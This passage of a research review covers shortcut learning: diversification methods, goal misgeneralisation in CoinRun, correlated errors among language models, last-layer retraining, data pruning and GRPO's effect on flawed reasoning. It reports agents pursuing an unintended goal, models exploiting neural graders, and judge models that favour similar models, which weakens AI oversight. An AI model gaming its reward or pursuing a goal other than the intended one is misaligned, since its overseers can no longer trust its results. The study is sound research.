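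Pagliardini and colleagues compare the accuracy of a single standard model with that of the better of two D-BAT models. When the colour of handwritten digits always matched the label in training, accuracy on randomly coloured digits was 12.3% for the standard model and 90.2% for the D-BAT model. On digits paired with cars or trucks, it was 50.0% for the standard model and 73.3% for the D-BAT model.

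The gains on more natural data varied. On Camelyon17, where a model detects tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 80.3% to 93.1%. When the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images, accuracy still reached 88.8%. But on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the change from 50.4% to 51.1% was within the variation between runs.

### What the unlabelled data must contain

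Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, tested both methods while varying the share of unlabelled examples on which the shortcut gives the right label. As expected from the table for the small example, D-BAT worked best when the shortcut was always wrong, and DivDis worked best when it was right half the time. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and changing the weight of the disagreement term or the number of models did not recover it. As the shortcut's share of right answers approached 100%, both methods did no better than guessing, because the unlabelled data then held no more information than the training data.

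Someone who doesn't know the shortcut can't easily check that share. In Lee and colleagues' test on chest X-rays, the model had to detect a collapsed lung, and the shortcut was a drain that doctors insert to treat it. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. But the researchers had chosen the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain, which required them to know about the drains already.

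Models can also disagree in ways unrelated to the core feature. A flexible network can fit the training labels and give almost any answers elsewhere. Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. With 100 unlabelled images, for example, 199 rules can all fit the training data even though any two disagree on at least half of those images and none is right on more than half.

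D-BAT and DivDis usually do better than this because networks learn some rules more readily than others, so the results also depend on the network. On the version of Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered the score by up to 20 points, even though Benoit and colleagues always counted the best model each method found. Training up to five models instead of two made no meaningful difference.

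The best architecture can even change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues trained D-BAT on the same labelled images with two different unlabelled sets. A simple network scored 89.2% with the first set and 55.4% with the second, while ResNet-18 scored 56.7% and 77.0%.

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge another way the second network can disagree with the first without learning anything useful. If the unlabelled images look different from the training images, the second network can learn to tell the two sets apart, then follow the shortcut on the training images and contradict it on the unlabelled ones.

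### The coin at the end of the level

The same ambiguity occurs in *reinforcement learning*, where a model, called an agent, learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts on the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin on the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every training level.

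In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach.

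They found the same ambiguity inside a single agent. Its training method used a second component, the *critic*, to predict future reward. The critic's predictions were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The same rewards had trained one component to move the agent right and the other to predict high reward near the wall.

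In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents also learned to find coins anywhere when the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. Designers therefore don't need models that disagree if they can produce such levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

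Training can also use such levels more effectively than by mixing them in at random. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises average reward, but not training that approximately minimises an agent's worst *regret*, the gap between the reward it gets in a level and the best it could have got. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods resisted the problem better than random variation did, although they didn't always find the ideal solution.

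Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem in *CoinRun* through disagreement, without any rewards from the new levels. Their agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. Their algorithm then compared what the agent had seen there with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person looked at a typical image for each and picked the coin, which supplied one bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels using that hypothesis as its reward.

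It reached the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.1% for a standard agent and 55.5% for a policy of always moving right. Without the human choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two hypotheses reached the coin in 65.4%. These results suggest that disagreement can help agents as well as classifiers. But the algorithm is proprietary to Aligned AI, where some of the researchers worked, so outsiders can't easily examine it. The standard agent also had no extra practice on the new levels, which may account for some of the difference.

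Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a single agent's own uncertainty could replace a second model. Their CoinRun agent asked an expert for help whenever it was unsure what to do. It rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin, and mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the far wall. Asking at random moments worked significantly better.

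To find out why, the researchers trained two controllers on the new levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first received raw images and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal representation. It called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent probably did not represent the coin. If so, a second model that reused that fixed representation could not have detected the coin either.

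### Models that share the same mistakes

Training several models, or taking several existing ones, is not enough if they all rely on the same shortcut. On Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut, two independently trained networks reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%, and choosing between them with DivDis's selection step raised this only to 36.0%. D'Amour and colleagues found that different random seeds can lead networks to different shortcuts, but in this experiment they did not produce a network that relied mainly on the bird.

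Language models from different companies also share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of over 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

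More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In the first set of questions, an increase of one standard deviation in a model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a developer. Some of this agreement may come from the questions. For example, if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the correct answer, and their agreement will count as a shared error.

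Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would have. This measure also shows that models' mistakes became more alike as their capabilities grew.

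Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the mistake as correct. This is a concern wherever one model checks another, including when a model's reward is based on testing its reasoning on a second model.

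*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one.

All of these measurements cover wrong answers. Two models that reach the same correct answer through the same shortcut count as two correct models, so the measurements can't show how often this happens. DivDis and D-BAT deal with such cases by training models to disagree, but they need examples on which the shortcut and the core feature lead to different answers.

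## Is the neglected feature learned anyway, and which examples teach the shortcut?

The preceding views differ on whether a network learns the core feature even when it relies on a shortcut. Automatic Feature Reweighting assumes that the earlier layers already represent the core feature, but the CoinRun agent that rarely asked for help probably didn't represent the coin at all. The views also differ on whether the trouble comes from the examples the shortcut gets wrong or those it gets right. Researchers have run experiments on both questions.

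### Networks that ignore a perfectly good feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features each determined the label perfectly but some were simpler than others. In one dataset, each example had 50 inputs. The first was positive for one class and negative for the other, so one threshold separated the classes. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

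To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples so that the feature no longer predicted the label. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple input, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex inputs at once, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could use the complex inputs, because they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers left out the simple one.

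The same thing happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone, and shuffling the vehicles had no effect on their outputs. One of these networks told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues call this an extreme case of *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules. The bias persisted when they made the simple input uninformative on a tenth of the examples, so that it was right only 95% of the time. The complex inputs were still always right, but the networks ignored them and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 100%, so they had memorised most of the examples where the simple input was wrong. Combining several independently trained networks didn't help,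 because they all ignored the complex inputs.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial data, where the features are easy to define. To address this, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, defined features more generally and showed that networks with one hidden layer have the bias.

### Retraining only the last layer

Shuffling shows which features affect a network's output. But a feature with no effect on the output could still be present in the earlier layers, if the last layer gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by retraining only the last layer on balanced groups, a method they called deep feature reweighting. The shortcut doesn't predict the label in such data, so if the retrained layer does well, the earlier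 layers must contain information about the core feature.

They used Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images and two easier versions, one that replaced the vehicle with a 7 or a 9 and one that replaced it with a coat or a dress. When the upper digit matched the label in every training image, the networks got 0% of the worst group right in all three versions. The new last layer did well with the lower digits and the clothes, but the vehicles, which are much harder to recognise than a 0 or a 1, remained hard to recover. When the upper digit matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, the new last layer was almost as accurate as a network trained without the upper digit, in all three versions.

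Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that varied in the share of birds shown on matching backgrounds. They tested the networks on ordinary images and on images of birds cut out and placed on plain grey. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
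| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained on no images of birds on the wrong background recognised birds about as well as the others once the background was removed. Retraining the last layer also helped with text, though less than on Waterbirds and CelebA. It raised worst-group accuracy from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

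If standard training already learns the core feature, methods such as group DRO may be doing less than they seem to. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared networks before and after retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% and group DRO 90.6% before retraining, and 91.1% and 90.0% after. Across the paper's datasets, no specialised method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining. Group DRO apparently helps mainly by giving the last layer better weights.

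However, Waterbirds is weak evidence that networks learn the core feature *from the biased data*, because the networks have usually already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues trained only the last layer of such a network on Waterbirds and got 88.2%. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before retraining the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of what a network learns. Training the whole network made a clearer difference on their other image datasets, and the networks in the digit experiments had no earlier training.

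Retraining the last layer also has limits on ordinary photographs. When an object's shape suggests one label and its surface texture another, a standard ImageNet network follows the shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with altered textures. A network trained only on such images follows the shape 81.4% of the time.

### How the strength of the correlation reconciles the results

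Shah and colleagues' picture experiment used a digit that always matched the label, and Kirichenko and colleagues got the same failure under that condition. The results diverge once a few training images break the pattern. A formula in *Complexity Matters* helps to explain why. Suppose that a fraction λ of the examples fit the shortcut and that the network already gives the shortcut its best weight. Compared with data in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, the pull towards the core feature is then multiplied by

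4λ(1 − λ)

The earlier example with 95 consistent and 5 conflicting cases gives the same result. Before the model has learned anything, each of the 100 cases pulls towards the core feature with a weight of 0.5, for a total of 50. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the total is 9.5, or 0.19 times as much. This ratio is about 0.04 when 99% of the cases fit the shortcut, and zero when all of them do. A network with a 99% shortcut therefore starts to learn the core feature about 25 times more slowly. Even at 99%, the networks in *Complexity Matters* eventually learned the core feature perfectly in experiments with an unlimited supply of new examples.

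Those networks used largely separate sets of neurons for the two features. The shortcut's neurons kept their role after the network had learned the core feature, especially when the correlation was strong. This separation explains how a new last layer can correct the network, since it can lower the weights on the shortcut's neurons without lowering those on the core feature's neurons.

The strength of the shortcut's correlation with the label doesn't fully explain why networks neglect other features. Shah and colleagues' simple input predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, and their networks still ignored the complex inputs. Because the training set was fixed, the networks could memorise the exceptions, which removed the remaining pressure to learn the complex inputs. Those inputs, with seven alternating bands, were also unusually hard to learn. The shuffling test can't rule out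 that earlier layers represented them weakly.

A network that has learned the core feature still needs a corrective signal, so someone has to supply or find examples that separate that feature from the shortcut. Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helps even when the new examples are as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining did much better than standard training when the groups were better balanced than in the training set, but no better when the balance was the same. These results didn't support their initial hypothesis that the benefit came from using examples the network hadn't trained on. They found that Automatic Feature Reweighting also works mainly by making the groups' weights more equal.

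### A hundred images with a line through them

The 95 consistent cases in the example are identical, so each contributes equally to the shortcut. Real training examples differ in how easy their core features are to recognise. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) found that this difference strongly affects how much each example contributes to the shortcut.

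They used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They first trained a network on the unaltered images and measured how far its predictions were from the correct labels after 10 of 160 epochs:

difficulty = length of (p − y)

Here p is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the ten classes, and y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Because the images did not yet contain a deliberate shortcut, this score mostly reflects the difficulty of the core feature.

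Mulchandani and Kim then drew a vertical line through the middle of 100 training images from one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set). They trained a new network and tested it on images from a second class, all with the same line. When the line was in the 100 easiest training images, the network mistook almost none of the test images for the first class, even with a wide line, but it mistook nearly all of them when the line was in the 100 hardest. Between these extremes, mistakes rose increasingly fast with the difficulty of the chosen images.

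The network relied on the line at first with both the easy and the hard images. After the early epochs, it stopped relying on the line with the easy images, but its reliance stayed the same or grew with the hard ones.

They repeated the test on MultiNLI. They removed every example that already contained a negation, then added the word "never" to 100 of the remaining 57,498 contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% with it in the easiest examples, and 1.0% with it in the hardest. The easy examples did some harm here, but far less than the hard ones.

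The weight formula suggests why. Once a network reaches a large margin on an easy image by recognising the object, that image has almost no weight, whether or not it contains a line. A hard image whose margin is still near zero pushes the network towards the line much more strongly. It also keeps pushing for longer, because the line is the easiest way to raise its margin.

A second experiment, by Mulchandani and Kim, removed examples instead of altering them. They trained a network to tell men from women in CelebA photographs, and in the training set some of the men wore glasses but none of the women did. The network tended to misclassify women with glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on these women, with little effect on overall accuracy. Removing the easiest 97% made no difference, so the remaining 3% were enough to teach the shortcut.

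This training set contains no women with glasses to give more weight to. Deleting some of the right examples can therefore weaken a shortcut even when nothing in the training set contradicts it. This works here because the network can recognise most men without relying on the glasses, but it would not work in the example with 95 identical cases.

### How the loss hides where the shortcut came from

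A hard image with a line has a high loss until the network learns to use the line, and a low loss afterwards. Its weight can then be as small as that of an image that was easy all along, so neither the loss nor the gradient at the end of training shows which of the two taught the network to use the line. This is another reason for influence methods to include checkpoints from early in training, when the two images' losses still differ.

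How much error sets can reveal also depends on the shortcut's strength. Mulchandani and Kim added either a strong or a weak line to random images of one class. With the strong line, almost all the marked images ended up in the easier half of the training set, because the line made even hard objects easy to classify, and the images without it stood out as difficult. With the weak line, the marked images were spread evenly from easiest to hardest, so an image's difficulty did not indicate whether it contained a line. The weak line still caused 13.8% of the test images to be misclassified, compared with 58.0% for the strong one.

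The men with glasses were also spread evenly, even when half of the men in the training set wore them. Just Train Twice would have no way to separate the men with glasses from the rest.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, give a condition under which errors do separate the groups early in training. They analyse a very wide network in which the shortcut has strength β_s, the core feature has strength β_c, and a fraction α of the examples fit the shortcut. If

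β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

then for some time at the start of training, the expected margin is positive on every consistent example and negative on every conflicting one. When 95% of the examples fit the shortcut, it only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature. When 60% fit, it has to be five times as strong.

### Whether to repeat hard examples or delete them

Just Train Twice repeats the examples that a network finds hard, while Mulchandani and Kim delete them. Each makes sense in a different setting.

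If the shortcut is strong, the hard examples are mostly those that contradict it, such as waterbirds on land. Repeating them helps, and deleting them would make the problem worse. If the shortcut is weak, the hard examples include those that teach it, such as men with glasses whom the network would struggle to classify without the shortcut. Repeating these would probably strengthen the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim deleted the hardest examples of each class in the glasses task, without labels for the shortcut, and this made the network much more robust. It also helped in a task where pictures of skis and dog sleds shared backgrounds such as snow and trees.

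For strong shortcuts, they used group labels to delete hard examples only from the groups that fit the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result may have little to do with difficulty, because they also made the two classes the same size. This required deleting at least 2,569 landbirds, all from the group on land, which raised the share of landbirds on water from 5% to about 17%. The glasses experiment is better evidence that the choice of examples matters. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses changed the mix of groups far more than removing 10% did, but only the smaller deletion helped.

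Someone who doesn't know the shortcut may not know which setting applies. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five ways of scoring difficulty on ten datasets. Keeping the difficult examples sometimes weakened the link between shortcut and label in the selected data, but did not reliably make models trained on that data more robust.

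### Scoring the shortcut and the core feature separately

An example can be hard because the shortcut gives the wrong answer or because its core feature is difficult to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi try to measure the two kinds of difficulty separately, without group labels. They first train a biased network, giving more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss, so that it relies increasingly on the shortcut. They then freeze it and train a second network with the loss

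loss = cross-entropy of (output of the second network + log of the biased network's probabilities)

When the biased network is confident and right, the sum already favours the correct label, so the second network has little to learn. When the biased network is wrong, the second has to outweigh it, which pushes it towards the core feature.

Each example gets two scores, its average loss over all epochs in the first network and in the second. Earlier work had linked this kind of average to how much a network must memorise an example. Because the average covers all of training, it also reflects high early losses on examples that end with a low loss. For the 100 Waterbirds images with the highest second scores, those scores closely matched the difficulty of the birds alone.

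The selection rule keeps the examples with a high shortcut score, most of which conflict with the shortcut. It fills the remaining places with shortcut-consistent examples whose core features are easy, leaving out those with hard core features, which Mulchandani and Kim found harmful. For very small selections, it draws examples from the whole range of core-feature difficulty to keep some variety.

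The table shows worst-group accuracy after training on 10% of each dataset, except in the first row. "Hardest" and "easiest" refer to a single difficulty score, the measure of early error that Mulchandani and Kim used. In the coloured digits, 99.5% of the training images fit the shortcut. MetaShift and UrbanCars are image datasets in which the background is the shortcut.

| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars |
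|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, classes weighted equally | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Easiest | 39.9% | 0.0% | 53.5% | 35.6% |
| Hardest | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Random, groups balanced | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Fazla and Hashemi's selection | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Keeping only the hardest images works far better than choosing images at random on the first two datasets and far worse on the other two. A single score evidently mixes different kinds of difficulty. But the networks trained on the hardest images from MetaShift and UrbanCars had average accuracies below 60%, so they had barely learned the task, and a shortcut may not be why they failed.

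Fazla and Hashemi's selection does well on all four datasets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it does no better than a random selection with balanced groups, so balance could account for the whole gain there. It beats the balanced selection by about 12 points on the coloured digits and 9 on MetaShift, but the gap on the coloured digits is uncertain because the balanced selection's results varied widely between runs.

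### An experiment to separate balance from difficulty

For strong shortcuts, it remains unclear whether deleting examples whose core features are hard to learn does anything beyond changing the balance of groups. It is also unclear whether deleting them stops a network from learning the shortcut or only from using it.

One experiment could answer both questions. Researchers would start with images that have no shortcut, measure the difficulty of each, and then add a strong shortcut for each class to a random 95% of its images. The other 5% would get another class's shortcut. From these images, the researchers would make three smaller training sets by deleting shortcut-consistent images. One set would lose the hardest of these, one the easiest, and one a random selection. Each set would lose the same number from each class, so all three would have the same balance of groups. The networks would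 have to start from random weights so that earlier training could not supply the core feature.

If worst-group accuracy were the same for all three, balance would explain the benefit. If it were highest after deleting the hardest images, those images would have a special role in teaching the shortcut, as they do when the shortcut is weak. The researchers could then fit two new last layers to each network on balanced data, one to predict the label and the other the shortcut. If the shortcut were just as easy to predict after deleting the hardest images, the deletion would have changed only how much the network used it. Repeating the test with 1% conflicting images and with none would show whether the answer depends on the strength of the correlation.

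## The view that rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a maths problem, but developers often train it with an outcome reward, which depends only on the answer. Some researchers argue that this is enough to improve the reasoning too, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

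Proponents of this view accept that unsound reasoning sometimes leads to correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's response to a competition problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola. The response included the false claim that the rhombus must be a square, but its final answer, 480, was correct. A response with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning is a *flawed positive*.

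### How an answer becomes an update

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a typical outcome reward for maths. The model must give its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, and a simple program checks it. The developers avoided using neural networks to grade answers or reasoning steps because they had found models learn to exploit such graders in large-scale training.

A common way to turn these marks into updates is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Training on one question has four steps:

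1. Sample a group of complete responses, called *rollouts*, from the model.
2. Give each rollout a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Calculate each rollout's *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the group's average.
4. Change the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

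The advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Older methods estimate the expected reward with a critic, like the one in the CoinRun agent. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves computation.

Suppose 6 of 8 rollouts are correct, and 2 of those 6 are flawed positives. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout, flawed or sound, gets an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) points out that GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. If the rhombus solution were one of the 6, training would make its false claim about the square more likely, along with the rest of the text.

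The size of this reward depends on how many of the other rollouts succeed:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A flawed positive therefore gets its largest reward on a hard question, where it may be the only correct rollout in the group.

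Each rollout has a direction in which the model could move to make that rollout more likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the whole update for a question is the average of these directions over the correct rollouts minus their average over the wrong ones, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the example, the flawed positives supply a third of the average over the correct rollouts, which the model moves towards.

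In supervised learning, a confident right answer based on a shortcut causes almost no update. Under GRPO, if a group of sampled responses includes both right and wrong answers, a right answer reached through flawed reasoning does cause an update, which makes that reasoning more likely.

### Groups in which every answer is correct

If all 8 rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The flawed positives go uncorrected, much as in supervised learning, but they aren't reinforced further. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual training statistics don't reveal this problem, because loss and accuracy look stable while the updates stop having any effect.

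Groups in which every answer is wrong also produce no update. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of G rollouts is unanimous is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model gets a question right 95% of the time, a group of 8 answers has a 66% chance of producing no update. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems with known success rates for a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of 8, 44% of the problems would produce no update. Even with groups of 64, 17% would produce none.

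Fully correct groups become more common as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025) addresses this with *dynamic sampling*, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. It reached the same performance in fewer steps with dynamic sampling than without it. But *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a test in which dynamic sampling held back further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75.

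Other methods change the size of the updates. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, multiply every advantage in a group by

(1 − share of correct rollouts)^γ

With γ = 1, the advantages in the example shrink to a quarter of their size, +0.14 and −0.43. The aim is to stop training from concentrating on common solutions and neglecting rare ones. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the average chance of solving a maths problem at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.1% to 70.3%.

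A unanimous group can also produce an update. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a method, RL-ZVP, that does this using the model's uncertainty about each token. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) analyses what happens when artificial failures join a fully correct group. Adding one such failure to 8 correct rollouts would give each of the 8 an advantage of about +0.33, but the paper warns that larger advantages don't lead to better performance.

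None of these methods checks the reasoning. Dynamic sampling does not correct the flawed positives in a fully correct group, and it uses the saved updates on mixed groups, where flawed positives earn a reward. With artificial failures, sound and flawed rollouts earn the same reward.

### Why sound reasoning should win on average

Wen and colleagues argue that the rewards for flawed positives matter less than they seem to, because unsound reasoning also produces most of the wrong answers. They call their main assumption the *Logic Prior*:

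α > β

Here α is the probability that a rollout with sound reasoning ends in the correct answer, and β is the corresponding probability for a rollout with unsound reasoning. They expect this to hold for models that have already learned a lot of knowledge and logic from text. They also assume that the group is large and that its rewards are not all the same.

Let s be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. The average reward is then

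μ = sα + (1 − s)β

Subtracting this average from α and from β, and dividing by the standard deviation σ, gives the expected advantages:

- sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −s(α − β)/σ

The first is positive and the second negative whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes sound reasoning steadily more common, even though the reward does not measure it. They expect this to speed up as sound reasoning becomes more reliable and lucky guesses become rarer.

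If both wrong rollouts in the group of 8 had unsound reasoning, then all 4 sound rollouts were right, as were 2 of the 4 unsound ones. The sound rollouts have an average advantage of +0.58. The unsound ones average −0.58, because the two right ones get +0.58 and the two wrong ones get −1.73. Training on this group therefore discourages unsound reasoning overall, even though half of the unsound rollouts earned a reward.

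The conclusion describes an average over many groups, and a single small group can look quite different. Plyusov and colleagues derive the chance that a mixed group of N rollouts contains no example of some rare kind of correct rollout. If a share μ of all rollouts is correct and a share τ is of the rare kind, the chance is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

Suppose half of a model's rollouts are correct, but only 5% are both correct and sound. With groups of 8, about 66% of groups will contain both correct and incorrect rollouts but none that is both correct and sound, so every rewarded rollout in those groups is a flawed positive. Training still favours sound reasoning on average, because sound reasoning gets a large advantage in the groups where it appears.

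The step from advantages to probabilities is also less secure than the rest of the proof. It assumes that sound reasoning will become more common if its average advantage is positive. In a neural network, however, all rollouts depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours one rollout can also change the probability of others.

### Flaws that usually give the right answer

The theorem compares sound reasoning with the average of all unsound reasoning, but some flaws are much more reliable than others. The same calculation works for any kind of rollout. If a kind of reasoning is right with probability a, its expected advantage in a large group is

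(a − μ)/σ

Training therefore favours any flaw that succeeds more often than the model's current average. Suppose half of the rollouts are sound and always right, a quarter contain a flaw that gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a quarter contain one that does so 10% of the time. The average success rate is again 75%.

| Kind of reasoning | Share of rollouts | Right answers | Expected advantage |
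|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 50% | 100% | +0.58 |
| Reliable flaw | 25% | 90% | +0.35 |
| Unreliable flaw | 25% | 10% | −1.50 |

Unsound reasoning still averages −0.58 overall, as the theorem requires, but the reliable flaw gains because the unreliable one pulls the average down.

This may not last. If the unreliable flaw disappears and sound rollouts outnumber the others two to one, the average success rate is about 97%. Rollouts with the remaining flaw now succeed less often than average, and their expected advantage falls to −0.37. But by then about 76% of groups of 8 contain only correct answers and produce no update, so the correction is slow.

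If the reliable flaw gives the right answer to *every* training question, training never corrects it. The flaw then has the same expected advantage as sound reasoning, for the same reason that labels cannot separate the bird from the background when the two always match. A flaw could even do better than sound reasoning, for example if the sound method needs a long calculation in which the model often makes mistakes.

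The proof applies to any trait that accompanies right answers, not only to sound reasoning. In a preprint of the same paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why rollouts get longer during training. If long rollouts are right more often, GRPO makes them more common, including on simple problems where the extra length serves no purpose. By the same argument, training favours shortcuts, which also accompany right answers.

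Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. A model may have biases or false beliefs from earlier training that happen to lead to correct answers, and GRPO could then reinforce them. They suspect this caused the poor readability and language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first training on worked examples. They also say the theorem covers only the training process and doesn't guarantee sound reasoning on new questions.

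### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

Experiments can test whether sound reasoning does become more common. Wen and colleagues studied this question because of a dispute about *Pass@K*, the probability that at least one of K sampled responses has the correct answer. Models trained with outcome reward do better than the *base models* they were trained from when K is 1, but the base models often catch up when K is large. Yue and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that the training adds no new reasoning and only reduces the number of attempts a model needs to find solutions it could already produce.

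Wen and colleagues reply that a base model can catch up by guessing. Their evidence comes mainly from AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who picked 1,024 such numbers at random would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

They therefore propose *CoT-Pass@K*, named after the "chain of thought" that a model writes before answering. If c of n sampled responses have the correct answer, the usual estimate of Pass@K is

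1 − (n − c choose K) / (n choose K)

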